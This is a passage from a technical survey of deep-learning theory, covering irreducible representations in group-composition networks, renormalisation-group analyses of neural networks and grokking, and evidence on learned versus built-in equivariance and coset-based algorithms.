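He and colleagues also found that units learn irreps with larger matrices more often, which seems to contradict the preference for small ones in *Sequential Group Composition*. They attribute this to the starting weights. For the 24 rearrangements of four objects, a random list of 24 weights spreads its strength evenly over 24 basic patterns. Nine of these patterns belong to each 3 by 3 irrep and one belongs to the sign irrep.

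The two results may be compatible, since one concerns how many units learn an irrep and the other how soon the network learns it. The network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed showed both effects. It learned the sign irrep after about 250 passes through the data and the standard irrep after about 50,000, but ended with 7 units for the sign irrep and 119 for the standard one. However, in 50 runs their networks never learned the largest irrep, of 6 by 6 matrices, although random starting weights should favour it most.

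### The group comes with the task

This account does better than the physical theories on the tests set out at the start. It describes hidden features directly, down to single units, and removing the waves or matrices from a trained network destroys its ability to compose group elements. It also makes predictions without fitting, including the largest margin, the order of learning and the required width. It does not yet predict which five frequencies a transformer will use.

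The weak point is that the training theorems assume hidden units that apply polynomials and training data that include every possible combination. Nanda and colleagues used ReLUs and trained on 30% of the sums. Single-frequency units appear in both settings, so the choice of activation seems to matter little here. But the missing data matter a great deal for grokking, because a network that trains on the complete table has no unseen examples on which to generalise late. The paper by He and colleagues leaves training on part of the table as an open problem.

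The researchers knew which group to look for. The training labels in these experiments are the entries of a group's composition table, so any network that predicts them has learned to compose the group's elements, and the mathematics of irreps lists the possible building blocks in advance. *Sequential Group Composition* cites reports of Fourier features in large language models doing arithmetic, but the group is known in advance for arithmetic too. Photographs and ordinary text have no such table. Many computations don't even form a group. Resetting a counter to zero, for example, can't be undone, and Marchetti and colleagues leave operations of this kind for future work.

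## Whether renormalisation predicts quantities measured in trained networks

Theories of group composition predict which irreducible representations a network learns first and how many hidden units it needs. The exact mapping between the renormalisation group (RG) and restricted Boltzmann machines made no such predictions, because it did not specify what each hidden unit responds to. Newer work mostly stops treating each layer as an RG step and uses renormalisation as a method of calculation. This is worthwhile only if someone can state a coarse-graining rule for a real network and the rule yields numbers that were not among its inputs.

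### What counts as scale

In a magnet, scale means distance, and a renormalisation step merges neighbouring spins. Hidden units have no positions, and we can list them in any order without changing the network. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, by Coppola, Helias and Ringel, calls the lack of a precise notion of scale for data or models a critical gap.

Renormalisation can be applied to a network in several ways. Lee, Lee and Yi (2024), in *Dynamic neuron approach to deep neural networks*, apply it along the network's depth. They treat each hidden unit's activity as a separate variable and add an energy penalty when it departs from the value computed from the layer below. Each energy term then involves only adjacent layers, so one can merge layers much as one merges spins in a chain. Their worked example has one unit per layer and a single training example, which they admit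 could be far from an actual network.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, by Greenspan and colleagues, mentions a language model's context length and the noise level in a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Noise wipes out texture before overall shape, so the noise level orders details from fine to coarse. The most developed calculations are more abstract and order the modes of a network's output by how easily the network learns them.

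### Removing what the network cannot learn

With a fixed kernel, noise of strength $\kappa$ and $P$ training examples, a network learns a fraction $\lambda_k/(\lambda_k+\kappa/P)$ of mode $k$, as explained earlier. It barely learns the modes with very small eigenvalues $\lambda_k$. Howard, Jefferson and colleagues (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, remove these a few at a time. The removed modes still fluctuate, and to the remaining modes the fluctuations look like extra noise:

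$$\kappa' = \kappa + \sum_{\text{removed}}\lambda_k .$$

If $\lambda_k=1/k^2$ and there is initially no noise, removing every mode above the tenth leaves an effective noise of about 0.095. By a rough argument, the number of learnable modes then grows in proportion to $P$, whereas with fixed noise it grows as $\sqrt P$. If the target's strength falls off like the eigenvalues, doubling the data halves the error, compared with a 29% reduction under fixed noise. Other researchers had already derived this exponent by a different route, so the RG recovers a known result.

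Howard and colleagues' one numerical test was very small. It used a kernel with two modes, one linear and one quadratic, and a fifth-degree target that has no overlap with either. Standard theory predicts an average output of zero. Their renormalisation group method makes the effective noise depend on the input, which produces a slight slope, and fits to many random sets of 100 examples showed the predicted trend. For the settings they list, the formula gives a slope of at most 0.03. They did not train a neural network, and their procedure has no rescaling step, so it cannot classify perturbations as relevant or irrelevant.

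### Modes in place of lengths

Coppola and colleagues add the rescaling. They assume that the kernel's eigenvalues fall as $k^{-1-\alpha}$, as they do for many real data sets. The network learns half of a mode when $\lambda_k=\kappa/P$, which puts the boundary between learnable and unlearnable modes at

$$k_P=\left(\frac{P}{\kappa}\right)^{1/(1+\alpha)} .$$

An RG step removes the highest modes, keeping a fraction $1/\ell$ of all modes, and renumbers the rest so that they fill the original range. In an infinitely wide network with strong noise, the modes do not affect one another, so removing some of them changes nothing else and only the renumbering matters. The renumbering multiplies $P/\kappa$ by $\ell^{1+\alpha}$, so $P/\kappa$ is relevant.

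In a network of finite width the modes do interact. Coppola and colleagues represent this with an extra term of strength $U$, proportional to the square of the total squared error. In most physical theories such a term grows or shrinks as a fixed power of $\ell$, whose exponent is called the scaling dimension. Here, the error in each mode has an average part, which varies smoothly from one mode to the next, and a random part, which is independent in each mode. Renumbering the modes stretches these two parts differently, so the growth exponent has no single value and can lie anywhere in a "scaling interval" one unit wide.

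Let the target's squared strength fall as $k^{-1-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is an exponent, not an inverse temperature. In the simplest case, $\beta=1+\alpha$, the interval runs from $2\beta-1$ to $2\beta$. For $\alpha=0.2$ that is 1.4 to 2.4, so halving the number of modes multiplies the effect of each interaction by a factor between 2.6 and 5.3. The exact value is uncertain, but the interaction is relevant because the whole interval is above zero.

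This leads to a kind of universality. The procedure stops at $k_P$, which rises with more data, so there are fewer modes to remove and the interaction grows less. Two networks with different values of $U$ therefore become more alike as $P$ increases, and both approach the infinitely wide network.

They approach it slowly, though. At infinite width, the part of the loss due to average errors falls as $P^{-\beta/(1+\alpha)}$ and the part due to fluctuations as $P^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=0.3$, the slower of these, the fluctuation part, falls as $P^{-1/6}$, and the slowest correction from the interaction falls as $P^{-1/3}$. Halving the correction's share of the loss would therefore take 64 times as much data. Coppola and colleagues expect significant deviations at any realistic amount of data.

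### What the simulations tested

Coppola and colleagues simulated noisy training for 50 million steps, with $\alpha=0.2$, $\beta=0.3$ and $U=0.05$, and measured the average error in each mode. The RG prediction was closer to the measured errors than both the infinite-width formula and a standard first-order correction to it. The largest discrepancies were near the boundary between learnable and unlearnable modes. The test of the predicted change in the learning curve was weaker, because the plot compares an approximate formula with a numerical solution of the same theory's equations.

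Coppola and colleagues also tried a version of hyperparameter transfer, which means tuning settings such as the learning rate on one network and reusing them on another. The usual transfer is from narrow networks to wide ones, and *μpscaling small models* (2026) cites only one formal proof that this works, which covers only linear networks. Coppola and colleagues instead changed the amount of data. Their first system had 1,000 examples and $\kappa\approx3.98$, which puts $k_P$ at mode 100. A second system with 500 examples and the same settings had larger errors. In a third, also with 500 examples, they took $\kappa$ and $U$ from the RG equations, and its errors matched those of the first system mode by mode.

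Much of that match comes from the basic formula for mode learning, in which $\kappa$ and $P$ appear only as a ratio, so half the data with half the noise gives the same average prediction. The RG only has to supply the remaining adjustment for interactions. Coppola and colleagues acknowledge that the demonstration depends on strong regularisation. In this regime their theory gives identical training and test errors, so it can't describe overfitting. They leave transfer between widths and comparison with networks trained on real data to future work.

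Given $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the theory predicts the exponents of the corrections, which concern the network's output and the loss. The interaction term can represent some of the change in a finite network's kernel, but the theory doesn't predict what any hidden unit responds to.

### Block spins made of hidden units

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, coarse-grain the hidden units. They trained 30 networks to add modulo 97, each on a random half of the sums and each with 500 hidden units that square their inputs. All 30 reached 99% test accuracy after 170 to 182 passes through the data. Average test accuracy rose fastest at pass 145, which they take as the transition point of grokking. In their comparison with a magnet, the number of passes corresponds to inverse temperature, weight decay to the magnetic field, and the sum of all squared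 weights to the order parameter. They concede that networks in the middle of training are not samples from an equilibrium distribution.

The coarse-graining goes as follows:

1. The spin $s_i$ of a hidden unit is the sum of its squared weights.
2. The coupling between two units is $J_{ij}=\partial^2L/\partial s_i\partial s_j$. It is large if both units respond to the same inputs and affect the same answers.
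3. To arrange the units in a line, Chen and colleagues choose positions $v_i$, with a fixed overall spread, that minimise $\sum|J_{ij}|(v_i-v_j)^2$. This puts strongly coupled units close together. The solution is an eigenvector of the graph of couplings, and they keep only the order it gives.
4. They merge neighbours in pairs, averaging the spins and adding up the couplings, so that 500 units become 250 blocks.
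5. They summarise the couplings by two numbers, the average strengths between nearest neighbours and between next-nearest neighbours.

Chen and colleagues did this for 65 combinations of training time and weight decay and fitted a linear rule that turns the two old numbers into the two new ones. The rule's eigenvalues are 1.57 and −1.62. Small changes grow in both directions, so both directions are relevant, which suits a transition that depends on both training time and weight decay. Because each step halves the number of units, the scaling exponents are the base-2 logarithms of the eigenvalues' sizes, 0.65 and 0.69. Standard formulas for a one-dimensional system convert these into five critical exponents. Chen and colleagues also estimated the five exponents directly from the training runs:

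| Exponent for | Measured from | Direct estimate | From the two eigenvalues | If both had size 1.59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat capacity | spread of training loss between runs | 0.549 | 0.556 | 0.512 |
| Order parameter | total squared weight | 0.545 | 0.503 | 0.488 |
| Susceptibility | spread of total squared weight between runs | 0.480 | 0.438 | 0.512 |
| Correlation length | spread of grokking times as $p$ varies | 1.400 | 1.444 | 1.488 |
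| Response to the field | squared weight as weight decay varies | 2.001 | 1.870 | 2.048 |

The direct estimates differ from the RG values by 1% to 10%.

### How much the agreement is worth

The five RG values come from only two numbers, which are almost equal in size but opposite in sign. Chen and colleagues attribute the minus sign to the form of the fitted matrix, whose off-diagonal entries dominate. Such a matrix has eigenvalues close to plus and minus a single number, here 1.59. The values in the last column of the table are calculated from that number alone, and each is within 12% of the direct estimate. The agreement therefore depends on little more than one fitted quantity.

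That quantity also depends on how a block's spin is defined. Chen and colleagues use the average of the block's two members. If they used the total instead, as they do for the order parameter, every new coupling would be a quarter as large. The eigenvalues would be 0.39 and −0.40, both directions would be irrelevant, and the same data would show no transition. Physicists normally settle such choices by requiring the couplings at the transition to stay the same after a renormalisation step. The fitted rule includes a free constant, so it does not impose this requirement.

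The line of units is also a construction. It is ordered to put strongly coupled units close together, yet the nearest 2.5% of pairs are only 2.1 times as strongly coupled as the farthest 2.5%. In the simple magnet, only neighbouring spins are directly coupled. Chen and colleagues compare their ordering with a random one, in which coupling does not decay with distance. A stricter control would apply their sorting method to shuffled couplings, where some decay should appear by chance.

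The wave algorithm described earlier suggests that the units would form separate clusters, one per frequency, rather than a line. If each unit has a single frequency, the output weights of units with different frequencies do not overlap, so the formula for $J_{ij}$ gives zero. The separation may be incomplete at pass 145, but nothing in the measurements favours a line over clusters.

Two averages summarise 124,750 pairs of units, and the fit between old and new averages gives most of its 65 points little weight. The central combination of training time and weight decay has a weight of 1, those one step away in training time 0.21, and those one step away in weight decay 0.05. The weights of all 65 points add up to only about 1.6, and the fit has to estimate six constants. The points also lie mostly along the direction whose eigenvalue is 1.57, so they give little information about the other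 direction, whose eigenvalue enters four of the five exponents.

The direct estimates also have weaknesses. The first three come from different stretches of training: passes 107 to 133 for the heat capacity, 180 to 256 for the order parameter and 153 to 171 for the susceptibility. The distance from the transition changes by a factor of only about three in each stretch, and many smooth curves look like power laws over such a short range. The spread of the total squared weight peaks at pass 118, not 145. Rubin and colleagues also calculated a first-order transition for modular addition, although their calculation was for equilibrium, and a first-order transition would not normally have critical exponents like these.

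Chen and colleagues studied the effect of size by varying the modulus $p$ over seven values in 350 runs, assuming that $p$ acts as the length of the system. But the line they coarse-grain consists of hidden units, and they used 500 of these in every run, so its length does not depend on $p$. Increasing $p$ also adds training examples, roughly in proportion to $p^2$, which could by itself make the runs more alike. It is unknown whether the exponents hold at any other width. The spins also carry no information about features, because the sum of a unit's squared weights is the same whichever frequency the unit responds to.

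### A programme for interpretability

Greenspan and colleagues want to use renormalisation to examine features, but they do not claim that neural networks are renormalisable in the strict sense. They start by distinguishing the coarse-graining that a network performs on its data from the coarse-graining that an analyst imposes on the network. A sparse autoencoder, for example, describes hidden activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary, and the analyst chooses the dictionary's size. With a larger dictionary, a pattern for "scientist" may split into separate patterns for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Greenspan and colleagues argue that the level of detail in such a tool should match the finest level at which the network has learned anything.

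Proponents hope for a guarantee they call separation of scales. Under this guarantee, no change confined to the details that a coarse description of a network leaves out could alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. Current tools provide no such bound, so an analyst who finds that a few features explain most of a network's activity cannot rule out that the rest matters in some rare case.

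The proposal contains no theorem that provides the guarantee and no measurement of it in a trained network. It calls for future work on a toy model, with synthetic data whose hierarchy is known, and on a general-purpose tool for real models. It does list ways a scheme could fail: the scale or the cut-off could be wrong, or a feature could shrink under coarse-graining and still control the outcome. A scheme that kept whatever varies most would have discarded the computation in the permutation network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed, because the matrix product the network relied on made up only a small share of the variance in its hidden units.

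### A decisive test

Modular addition is a good task for testing the grokking exponents, because the features are known and the networks take little compute to train. A test would have to fix the coarse-graining rule, the definition of a block's spin and the fitting ranges beforehand, and repeat the whole procedure at widths of, say, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 units. If the line of hidden units is the physical system, its length is the width of the network, and the exponent of 1.444 implies that doubling the width narrows the transition to about 62% of its former range. The same procedure should fail on shuffled couplings, and on networks trained on random answers, where there is no general rule to learn.

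To test the theory of output modes, one would measure $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on a real data set before training, estimate $U$ from networks of one width, and predict the learning curves at other widths under ordinary, weak regularisation. To test a claim about hidden features, one would also need to specify which parts of the hidden activity count as irrelevant under the scheme and how much the output can change without them, then delete those parts and measure the change.

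## Whether trained networks become invariant, and whether that makes them accurate

Testing whether a network is invariant is easier than testing whether it renormalises its input, because researchers don't have to choose a coarse-graining rule. They shift or stretch an image and measure how much the output or the hidden activity changes.

Such measurements bear on three claims that people often conflate: that ordinary training makes networks invariant, that more invariant networks are more accurate, and that invariance causes the accuracy. A large network trained on a lot of data might be both more invariant and more accurate than a small one without either property causing the other, so testing the causal claim requires an intervention.

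### Shifts and aliasing

Convolutional layers are equivariant to shifts by whole pixels, but in 2018 Aharon Azulay and Yair Weiss reported that small shifts of a picture could greatly change the output of networks built from them. A year later Richard Zhang traced such inconsistencies to subsampling, in which a layer keeps only some positions, often every second one. If a row of pixels alternates between 1 and 0, keeping every second pixel gives a row of 1s, or a row of 0s if the pixels are first shifted by one. This effect, in which detail too fine for the new grid appears as a false coarse pattern, is called aliasing. Zhang's remedy was to blur before subsampling. In this example, averaging each pixel with its neighbour gives ½ everywhere, with or without the shift.

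Nonlinear functions also cause aliasing. Squaring a wave with 3 cycles across 8 pixels produces one with 6 cycles, which is too many for 8 pixels to show, so a false wave with 2 cycles appears instead. When the picture moves half a pixel to the right, the false wave moves one and a half pixels to the left. Tests with whole-pixel shifts miss this. Moving the picture one pixel to the right moves the false wave three pixels to the left, but because the false wave repeats every four pixels, it looks as if it had moved one pixel to the right.

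Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, therefore measured the effect of a vanishingly small shift. If $S_t$ shifts a picture by a distance $t$, the Lie derivative of a network $f$ is

$$\mathcal{L}f(x)=\lim_{t\to0}\frac{S_{-t}\,f(S_t\,x)-f(x)}{t}.$$

The derivative is zero for an equivariant network. Class scores have no position, so the step $S_{-t}$ does nothing to them and the derivative measures invariance. A network's equivariance error is the sum of each layer's own error multiplied by how strongly the later layers amplify or damp it.

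In convolutional networks, much of the error came from subsampling and nonlinear functions. In vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them roughly as a language model processes words, the cutting step was the largest single source of error. In a 50-layer residual network, each layer's share of the error was almost the same under rotation and scaling as under shifts, which suggests that aliasing is the common cause.

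Gruver and colleagues then compared 410 trained image classifiers. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant to shifts than vision transformers, even though vision transformers don't use convolution throughout. Zhang's blurring reduced a residual network's equivariance error, but a better training recipe or more data could reduce it further. One such recipe blended pairs of pictures and pasted pieces of one into another, which has no obvious connection with shifts.

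These figures describe outputs, but Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi had measured equivariance in hidden layers in 2015. *On the effect of pooling on the geometry of representations* (Bécigneul, 2017) cites their work among the studies that found features becoming more invariant with depth. One reason is averaging over neighbouring positions, as in the scattering transform. For plain averaging over a square window of side $a$, Bécigneul's theorem implies that a small shift of $\epsilon$ both horizontally and vertically changes the result by at most about $4\epsilon/a$ of the picture's norm. For a one-pixel shift and a 40-pixel window, this bound is 10%.

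The training data also matter. Data augmentation adds transformed copies of the training examples. *SEIS* (2026) scores each layer for equivariance to transformations such as rotation and stretching. In an 18-layer residual network, the deeper layers scored about 0.62 with augmentation and 0.45 without it. Augmentation thus helped those layers preserve information about the transformation, which a purely invariant layer would have discarded.

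### How a transformer comes to ignore rotation

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, two blocks with one attention head each, to classify objects given as clouds of points in space. Its only built-in symmetry is that the order of the points does not matter.

The network needed only a few transformed copies of each object to learn invariance to shifts or changes of size, and somewhat more for rotations. Combinations of these were harder to learn. Transformations that alter angles, such as shears, were hardest, and accuracy stayed lower even with many copies. When Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained on small transformations and tested on larger ones, the learned invariance extended beyond the training range, most easily for changes of size and least easily for shifts.

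In a transformer's attention step, each point gathers information from the others according to a score. For points $x_i$ and $x_j$ in $d$ dimensions it is

$$s_{ij}=\frac{x_i^{\top}B\,x_j}{\sqrt d},$$

where training determines the matrix $B$. If $B$ is a multiple of the identity, the score depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, and no rotation changes it. $B$ can also depart from this, because attention depends only on the differences between one point's scores. In a transformer trained with 16 rotated copies of each object, the attention patterns for new objects hardly changed when the objects turned. Here the invariance is visible inside the network, at the step where the theory says it could arise.

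Ordinary training produces approximate invariance, and the data and training method can matter more than the architecture. This invariance is weaker on unfamiliar inputs. Gruver and colleagues found that classifiers were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less so on medical images of tissue and retinas. Convolutional networks had no advantage there either.

### Stability to bending and stability to noise

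Among the 410 classifiers, the more accurate ones tended to have smaller errors under shifts, rotations and shears. The relation is less simple for smooth deformations, which motivated the scattering transform.

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, bent pictures at random. Each pixel moved by a sum of sine waves with random heights, and the frame stayed fixed so that nothing was cut off. They object that earlier tests with shifts had cropped the pictures or made them unlike the training data. A typical pixel near the centre moved by about one pixel width. They then compared the effect of bending with that of noise:

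$$R_f=\frac{D_f}{G_f},\qquad D_f=\frac{\langle\lVert f(\tau x)-f(x)\rVert^2\rangle}{\langle\lVert f(x)-f(z)\rVert^2\rangle},\qquad G_f=\frac{\langle\lVert f(x+\eta)-f(x)\rVert^2\rangle}{\langle\lVert f(x)-f(z)\rVert^2\rangle}.$$

Here $\tau x$ is the bent picture, $z$ is another test picture, and $\eta$ is random noise that changes the pixels as much as bending does on average. The brackets stand for a typical value over the test set. If $R_f=1$, the network is as sensitive to bending as to noise of the same size.

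Before training, $R_f$ was close to 1 at every depth. In modern convolutional networks, training brought it down to between 0.01 and 0.1 at the output, falling steadily from layer to layer. In a fully connected network, training raised it. In LeNet, a convolutional network from 1989, it fell below 1 on only one data set, to about 0.6.

Petrini and colleagues trained 15 architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The correlation between $R_f$ and test error, both on logarithmic scales, was 0.97, and the error was roughly $0.2\sqrt{R_f}$. A network with $R_f=0.01$ would thus make about 2% errors, and one with $R_f=1$ about 20%. The correlation for $D_f$ alone was 0.62. On other data sets the ratio had less of an advantage:

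| Data set | Correlation of test error with $D_f$ | With $R_f$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet (photographs) | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.87 | 0.81 |

$R_f$ can fall because a network has become more sensitive to noise, even if it has not become more stable to bending. If $D_f$ stays at 0.1 while $G_f$ rises from 0.1 to 1, $R_f$ falls from 1 to 0.1. In the experiments, the networks always became more sensitive to noise with more training data, while their sensitivity to bending rose in some cases and fell in others.

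Petrini and colleagues use a simple example to explain why more accurate networks might also be more sensitive to noise. Suppose a point's label depends only on its horizontal position, and two training points with opposite labels lie just either side of the boundary but far apart vertically. If a network ignores vertical position, its output must change steeply between the two points, and therefore along the whole boundary. This makes the network both more accurate and more sensitive to noise. A network that uses vertical position can fit both points with a gentle slope, but it learns less about where the boundary is.

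Invariance and accuracy are correlated, but the strength of the correlation depends on the transformation, the data and how the measure of invariance is normalized. These correlations don't establish a cause, because the 15 architectures differ in much besides their stability. When one of them was pretrained on a larger set of photographs before training on CIFAR-10, both its accuracy and its $R_f$ improved, but the extra data could have improved each separately.

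### Building the symmetry in

A more direct test is to build a symmetry into one network, for example with group convolutions, and train a similar network to learn it from augmented data.

The best-known departure from built-in symmetry is AlphaFold 3, a 2024 Google DeepMind system that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind. AlphaFold 2 had layers that were equivariant by construction. Santos-Escriche and colleagues describe how AlphaFold 3 replaced this constraint with data augmentation, and many other systems have followed. AlphaFold 3 shows that a leading system can do without equivariant layers. But much else changed between the two versions, so we cannot tell from comparing them what equivariant layers would have added.

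In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled comparison between an ordinary transformer and one equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections. They simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fell and collided, and trained both transformers to predict the objects' next positions from the previous two moments. The task's symmetry is exact as long as the direction of gravity turns with the scene.

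With few training scenes, the equivariant transformer did far better than the ordinary one trained without augmentation. Augmentation closed this gap after thousands of passes through the data. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) cites a similar result for spherical images, where large networks trained with enough augmentation matched equivariant ones.

More surprisingly, the equivariant transformer also won when data were practically unlimited. For a training budget of $C$ arithmetic operations, the best achievable losses were about

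$$L_{\text{ordinary}}=\frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}},\qquad L_{\text{equivariant}}=\frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}.$$

For budgets between $10^{16}$ and $10^{19}$ operations, the equivariant model's loss was about half that of the ordinary transformer. By the first formula, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss. The ratio between the fitted losses falls slightly as budgets grow, from 2.3 to 1.8, but the exponents are uncertain enough that the true ratio may be constant.

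Brehmer and colleagues point out that they measured training compute in operations rather than time. Two of their networks with the same operation count could differ tenfold in training time because graphics processors ran the equivariant one less efficiently, which could cancel most of its advantage. Their largest training run also used about a millionth of the operations that the largest language models of the time required.

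### Molecules

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of equivariance grows with scale. Their networks predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom. The energy stays the same when the molecule turns, and the forces turn with it. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules and fitted the loss to $C^{-\gamma}$. The last column below follows from $\gamma$:

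| Network | How it describes geometry | $\gamma$ | Extra computation to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message-passing network | raw positions, no rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | vectors | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | higher irreps of the rotation group | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

The ordering was the same when they measured training time in hours, which partly answers the objection that equivariant layers are slow. With only 1% of the molecules and 100 passes through them, augmentation stopped the ordinary network from overfitting and restored its exponent of about 0.14, but eSEN's lead still grew.

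Ngo and Ravanbakhsh attribute the exponents to the degree of symmetry in the architecture. But most of the difference in the table is between EGNN and eSEN, which are both equivariant to rotations. Within eSEN, the exponent improved when they allowed higher irreps, although the symmetry stayed the same. The exponent seems to depend mostly on how richly the hidden features can describe directions in space. Equivariance provides a systematic way to build such features, and the results do not separate its effect from that of the richer features.

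By contrast, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, gave a plain transformer the coordinates and types of the atoms but no rule about which atoms interact. With a billion parameters, it predicted energies and forces about as accurately as an eSEN network trained on the same molecules with the same amount of computation.

Its hidden layers also developed some of the structure that engineers usually build in. On average, attention between atoms fell with distance $r$ roughly as $1/r^2$ in early layers and as $1/r$ in later ones. To check that this came from the data, Kreiman and colleagues trained new transformers on synthetic energies that followed $1/r$, $1/r^2$ or $1/r^4$. Attention fell off faster when the law was steeper, and it matched the law more closely with more data and larger networks. Distance does not change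 when a molecule rotates, so attention that depends on distance is a step towards rotational invariance, but an average over many pairs does not show that attention depends on distance alone.

The two papers used different ordinary networks. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had trouble training plain transformers stably at scale, so they used a message-passing network instead, in sizes that fit on one graphics processor. Kreiman and colleagues first trained their transformer to predict energies and forces sorted into bins, then the exact values. A better training method may explain why their transformer matched eSEN. The two models tied at one computing budget, so it is also unclear whether eSEN would do better with more computation.

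### Photographs

Building in symmetry can improve accuracy even on photographs, where the case for it looks weaker because cameras are usually held upright. In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) made ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, equivariant to quarter-turns. The equivariant version had as many hidden values in its last layer as the original but a sixth of the parameters. They trained both versions from scratch on nine collections of between 3,300 and 262,000 pictures. The equivariant version was more accurate in all 27 paired runs, by 10.26 percentage points on average.

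The gain shrank as the collections grew. A fitted line puts it at about 14 points for 10,000 pictures, 4 points for 100,000, and zero for about 267,000. When both versions were pre-trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, the ordinary network scored 2.84 points higher. On photographs of aircraft, pre-training raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 29% to 86%, compared with 57% for the equivariant network trained from scratch.

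At first, the equivariant network classified pictures less than half as fast as the ordinary one, but after Hölzl and colleagues reorganised the calculations, the two were equally fast.

If the benefit came from a symmetry in the data, it should have been largest where pictures have no natural orientation. To measure this, Hölzl and colleagues trained a classifier to tell original pictures from randomly rotated ones. It succeeded 87.6% of the time for the aircraft, which is practically the maximum, since a quarter of the random rotations leave a picture unchanged. For microscope slides of tissue, it did no better than chance. Yet the equivariant network gained 27.87 points on the aircraft and only 1.85 on the slides. Across all nine collections, the size of the collection predicted the gain, but this measure of symmetry did not.

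The gain did not come from an invariant answer either. Hölzl and colleagues built a version whose final features were the same for all four orientations of a picture, and it scored 4.97 points lower on average than the version that kept the orientations apart. When they replaced the better network's separate classifier weights for the four orientations with their average, accuracy fell by 9.19 points, so the classifier had been using orientation. Training the ordinary network to be invariant to quarter-turns through augmentation lowered its accuracy by 7.71 points.

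Built-in equivariance can therefore make a network more accurate, especially when data are scarce or when the symmetry is exact, as it is for molecules. There is much less evidence that invariance itself causes the improvement. Besides the results with photographs, there is an experiment by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, who added a term to an ordinary network's loss that penalised its errors on five rotated copies of each molecule. Training took six times as much computation, and the loss fell no faster as computation increased than it did without the term.

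## Whether networks trained on the same group find the same algorithm

Composing the elements of a known group is much simpler than classifying photographs, and researchers know which features to look for in the weights, but they disagree about what networks do with those features. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that a network trained to compose rearrangements of five objects looks up two matrices and multiplies them. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task and found no matrix multiplication, except for the sign irrep, whose matrices are single numbers. They concluded that the network uses cosets instead.

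### Sorting rearrangements into blocks

A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group. It divides the whole group into equal-sized blocks called cosets. For example, three objects can be rearranged in six ways. The two that leave object 1 in place, doing nothing and swapping the other two objects, form a subgroup. One set of its cosets sorts the six rearrangements by where object 1 ends up, giving three blocks of two. A second set sorts them by which object ends up in place 1.

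Suppose a hidden unit has to detect whether two rearrangements, one after the other, take object 1 to place 3. They do if the first takes object 1 to some place and the second moves whatever is in that place to place 3. The unit gives the first rearrangement the value 2, 0 or −2, according to whether it takes object 1 to place 1, 2 or 3. It gives the second the value −2, 0 or 2, according to whether it fills place 3 from place 1, 2 or 3. The two values cancel exactly when the places match:

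| | Second fills place 3 from place 1 | From place 2 | From place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First takes object 1 to place 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| First takes object 1 to place 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| First takes object 1 to place 3 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The ReLU turns the negative sums into zeros. If the unit is on, object 1 has not ended up in place 3, but if the unit is off, object 1 may or may not be there. A second unit with all the signs reversed covers the remaining cases. Nine such pairs of units, one for each object and place, would identify any rearrangement of three objects.

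Stander and colleagues reached this interpretation after noticing a unit whose inputs took only a few distinct values. They then compared every hidden unit in 128 networks trained on five objects, and in 100 trained on six, with every subgroup of the corresponding group (156 for five objects and 1,455 for six). For each subgroup, they added up the variance of the unit's input within each coset and divided by the total variance, which gives zero if the input is constant on every coset. The lowest value was below 1 for more than 99% of the units, and usually below a millionth. Removing the other units left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the remaining two.

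Cosets also explain why the output scores resemble traces of matrices, which Chughtai and colleagues had taken as evidence for their reading. Suppose a network scores each answer by counting how many objects that answer puts in the same place as the right answer does. With three objects, the right answer scores 3, answers that differ from it by a swap score 1, and those that differ by a rotation score 0. The corresponding traces are 2, 0 and −1, each one less than the score.

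### Tests that both readings pass

Stander and colleagues also altered the trained networks in ways that should help or harm a coset algorithm. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these tests on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, a 53-hour clock has no subgroups apart from the hour 0 alone and the whole clock, so it offers a network no useful cosets. The results went the same way:

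| Change to the network | Accuracy, five objects | Accuracy, 53-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the lookup tables of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.2% |

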